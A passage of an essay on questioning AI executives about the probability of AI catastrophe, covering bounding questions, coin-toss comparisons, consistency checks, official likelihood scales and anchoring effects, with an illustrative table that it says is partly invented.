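An executive who won't give a single probability may still give limits. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 AI models for a best estimate and for limits they were 90% confident in. When the models reasoned for as long as possible rather than at a medium level, their best estimates hardly changed, but their upper limits rose by 2.7 percentage points on average.

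An executive can avoid giving a useful answer by ruling out only absurd values, such as 99%. The interviewer can then ask about 50%, 10%, 1% and 0.1% in turn until the executive declines to rule one out. An executive who rules out 10% but not 1% has given a useful upper limit of 10% without volunteering a number.

The next question is whether the disaster is more likely than an event whose probability is known, such as tossing seven heads in a row (about 0.8%) or ten (about 0.1%). An executive who dislikes percentages may still be willing to say which is more likely. The easiest way to avoid answering is to choose a comparison whose probability nobody knows, as LeCun did with nuclear war.

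Comparisons with official safety limits need more care. MIT Sloan describes the risks in the Delphi study as far above standard thresholds for tolerable risk. Britain's safety regulator, for instance, has treated an accident that kills 50 or more people at a single industrial site as intolerable if its chance exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. LEAP's 62% by 2050 comes to about 4% a year if the risk is constant, which is nearly 200 times the British limit, but LEAP's question covered all the AI in the world rather than one site.

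Finally, the interviewer can ask what would change the executive's mind. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 experts and forecasters about events that would shift their estimates of extinction by 2100, and turned the answers into 75 precise questions. One is whether, by 2030, AI systems will do any of several things, such as stop at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. Eight forecasters judged the questions that resolve by 2030 to be nine times as informative, on average, as popular questions about AI on forecasting websites. Even the best one provided only about 6% of the maximum possible information about extinction, so no single event is likely to settle the argument.

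Executives can avoid being tested by naming an event so extreme that it will probably never happen, such as an AI openly declaring war. McCaslin and colleagues required each event to be at least 10% likely, in some cases assuming that an earlier event had happened. An interviewer can set a similar minimum and then check whether the answer is consistent. Suppose an executive gives a catastrophe a 2% chance and says that a particular test result, which is 20% likely, would raise this to 8%. The possible later estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average 2%, so if the result doesn't occur, the estimate must fall to 0.5% (0.2 × 8% + 0.8 × 0.5% = 2%). An executive who would raise the estimate after bad news but not lower it in the absence of that news is inconsistent.

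### Altman on Capitol Hill again

The table applies this procedure to the July 2026 exchange. Altman did say "very low", and the joke about statistics is based on TMZ's paraphrase of his reply. The other evasions are invented.

| Question | Likely evasion | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| What are the odds that AI causes a disaster that kills over a million people by the end of 2035? | "Very low." | Is that below one in ten? Below one in a hundred? |
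| What is the highest probability you couldn't rule out? | "Anyone with an exact number must be better at statistics than I am." | It doesn't have to be exact. Would you rule out 50%? |
| Is it likelier than tossing ten heads in a row? | "This isn't like tossing coins." | If both bets paid the same, which would you take? |
| Are you assuming that AI can do things beyond human ability by 2030? | "We're investing heavily in safety." | What would the odds be if that work failed? |
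| What could happen by the end of 2027 that would double your estimate? | "If we saw something dangerous, we'd stop." | Which test result or incident would count? |

A reporter walking beside Altman might have time only for the first question and its follow-up. If he answered "below one in a hundred", people could check the claim in 2036. His probability of extinction by 2035 would also have to be below 1%, because extinction would include those million deaths. He could answer the last question without revealing his estimate, by saying what would double it.

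Altman could refuse every question, and viewers might sympathise with him if the reporter seems pushy. But a series of specific refusals is more informative than one general refusal, especially if he won't even rule out a probability of 50%.

### Official vocabularies

Some institutions define "unlikely" for their writers. Intelligence Community Directive 203 does so for US intelligence analysts, and the IPCC has its own scale for climate reports.

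| Term | US intelligence | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| "very likely" | 80–95% | 90–100% |
| "likely" | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| "unlikely" | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| "very unlikely" | 5–20% | 0–10% |
| lowest term on the scale | 1–5% ("remote" or "almost no chance") | 0–1% ("exceptionally unlikely") |

The scales differ, so a 15% risk is "very unlikely" to an intelligence analyst but only "unlikely" to an IPCC author. Both also distinguish how likely an event is from how much confidence to place in that judgment. An executive could likewise say that a catastrophe is very unlikely but that the evidence is poor, which is as modest as "not zero" and more informative.

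A similar rule could apply to AI companies' reports on their own models. In a 2025 pilot report, Anthropic concluded that the risk of its models contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage was very low but not completely negligible. Readers had to guess what that meant, as they did with Altman's answer. A regulator could require companies to print a probability range beside every such phrase, since readers understand these phrases much better with numbers next to them.

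Neither existing scale would work without changes, because they don't distinguish between risks below about 1%. A 0.5% chance of extinction and a one-in-a-million chance would both be "exceptionally unlikely", though the first is 5,000 times the second. Regulators in other industries have words for much smaller probabilities. On European medicine leaflets, a "very rare" side effect affects fewer than 1 in 10,000 people. In aircraft certification, an "extremely improbable" failure is expected at most about once in a billion flight hours. But medicine regulators can count patients and aviation engineers can test parts, while AI companies would have to rely far more on judgment.

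Companies could also avoid the official terms by writing that AI "could" cause a catastrophe, as Anthropic did in its prospectus, so the rule would need to list specific events and require a term for each. A company also has an incentive to choose the lowest term every time, whereas intelligence analysts usually have no financial stake in the answer and have editors who enforce the vocabulary. The rule would still help, because an internal email that said 5% would plainly contradict a published "below 0.1%" but not a published "very low".

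### Objections to asking for numbers

A number can influence people even when they know it is arbitrary. In one experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune before asking people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median guess was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. A widely quoted p(doom) may have a similar effect. If an interviewer mentions Amodei's 25% before asking Altman for his estimate, the figure may influence his answer. It is safer to ask an open question first and mention other people's estimates only if the executive refuses to give one.

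Repetition can also make a guess look like a consensus. The median estimate in Kauk's survey of AI models was 10%, with 90% of the models between 3.5% and 15.8%. The middle 90% of human researchers' answers to the same question ranged from 0% to 70%. Nearly a fifth of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk concludes that the models were probably repeating published opinions. If so, treating their agreement as new evidence would count those opinions twice.

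Executives may also choose a number for its effect. Harford tells a story about an astrologer whom King Louis XI of France planned to execute. Asked to predict his own death, the astrologer replied that he would die three days before the king. The forecast was precise, but he gave it to save his life, so nobody should take it as his honest opinion. Precise questions can't stop an executive from inventing a number, but they do give the executive something to lose if the event is small enough and soon enough for people to check.

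A company's commitment to safety thresholds may be more useful than its chief executive's p(doom). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published policies that describe dangerous abilities, such as substantially helping someone make a biological weapon, and promise stronger safeguards for models that have them. Outsiders don't need to wait for a disaster to check whether a company kept its promise, and the company doesn't have to estimate the probability of anything unprecedented.

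But companies write these thresholds themselves, run many of the tests and can change the rules. OpenAI's 2025 policy allows it to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Words such as "substantially" are open to interpretation, as "very low" is. Some risk also remains after a company has added every safeguard it promised, so someone has to judge whether that risk is acceptable.

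An interviewer can ask what probability of catastrophe would make the company stop development. Altman has said that he would pause or stop AI development if he had to. If he named one in a hundred as his limit, the interviewer could then ask who at OpenAI estimates the current risk, and how often.
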